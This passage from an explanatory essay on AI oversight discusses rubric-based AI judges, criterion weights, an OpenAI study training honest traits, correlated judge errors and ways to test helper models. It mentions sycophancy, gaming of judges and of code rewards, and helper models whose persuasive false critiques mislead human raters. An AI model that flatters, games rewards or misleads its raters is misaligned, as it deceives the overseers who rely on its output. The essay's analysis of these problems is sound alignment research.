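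A principle such as "choose the more honest answer" makes judgements more uniform because every comparison uses the same standard, but it contains no information about leases. An AI judge might still catch the wrong notice period, since it can read 40 pages faster than any rater, but it would get that information from the lease rather than the principle. If the judge sees only the answers, or misses the schedule, it can apply the principle correctly and still choose the wrong answer.

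A rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular question, can supply facts that raters don't know. A solicitor could read a lease once and write the criterion "says that the tenant must give two months' notice". Any rater could then apply it to thousands of answers without understanding property law. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, uses rubrics written by physicians. However, any mistake the expert makes in a rubric will affect the scores of all the answers in the same direction.

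The weight given to each criterion also matters. Suppose the lease rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. An answer that gets only the notice period wrong scores 9, while a correct answer that leaves out two minor points scores 8. Training would favour the wrong answer even though the judge noticed the error, unless the notice period criterion had a larger weight. A badly chosen criterion can do even more harm, as in Meta's sycophancy study, where one criterion rewarded avoiding corrections.

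Rubrics need the least outside knowledge when the prompt and answer contain all the evidence, as when a judge checks whether an answer kept to a format. For example, Chang and colleagues report that Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, which used a rubric, raised the score on one test from 63.8% to 77.8%, and that they saw no serious gaming of the judge. A judge can't tell from the prompt and answer alone whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

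In 2026 OpenAI used rubrics to reinforce general traits, including truthfulness. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model generate conversations to test 15 traits in 12 subject areas. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant mentioned earlier. The rubric rewards the assistant for clearly retracting the claim, inventing no new citations, and separating the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on ulcerative colitis, a related condition.

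Most of these criteria reward honest conduct and don't require the judge to know whether the trial exists. This could be an advantage, because an assistant that can't verify a claim is right to say so whether or not the claim is true. But an assistant could also learn to hedge this way out of habit, even when it has good evidence. The criterion about separating the evidence on the two diseases does require medical knowledge, and it is only as reliable as its source.

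The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, which covered areas including deception, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Training on the health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of gaming rewards in code.

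This is good evidence that rewarding honest behavior in one area can affect behavior in others. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, since a model can become more candid without knowing more. Many of the tests were OpenAI's own. In a post about the work, OpenAI says the traits aren't meant to settle which values AI should have.

### When the helper is wrong

All this help comes from a model or an expert who may be wrong. If a critic learned the same myth about the Great Wall as the model it is judging, it won't flag answers that repeat the myth and may flag answers that correct it. Adding more AI judges may not solve this, because their errors are correlated. In *SLMJury* (2026), the top judges shared most of their mistakes, so the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

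A helper model can mislead raters even when it can identify the correct answer. If developers train it on raters' approval, they reward it for sounding convincing, as they do the chatbot. A persuasive false critique could be worse than no help, because it could convince a rater who was right to reject the correct answer.

Raters may not need to trust a helper whose claims they can check. "Paragraph 4 says two months" is useful even from an unreliable critic, because the rater can read paragraph 4. This works only if the rater checks, and in the two unsuccessful pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, the judges often didn't. In the detective experiment, people who explained their verdict with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that directing people's attention to evidence would make them more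 accurate, but that would be easy to test.

Supporters of debate reply that an opponent can expose a misleading helper. The word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggest that this can work if neither side can win by exploiting the judge. An opponent is less useful when both debaters are copies of one model and share a false belief, since neither would challenge it.

Developers can also measure how much a helper misleads people. They could plant errors in some answers, as McAleese and colleagues did, and attach convincing false critiques to some correct ones. If the help works, raters should reject more of the answers with planted errors without rejecting more of the correct ones. But someone has to know about an error to plant it, so this test can't show how raters and their helper would handle a mistake that everyone involved believes.
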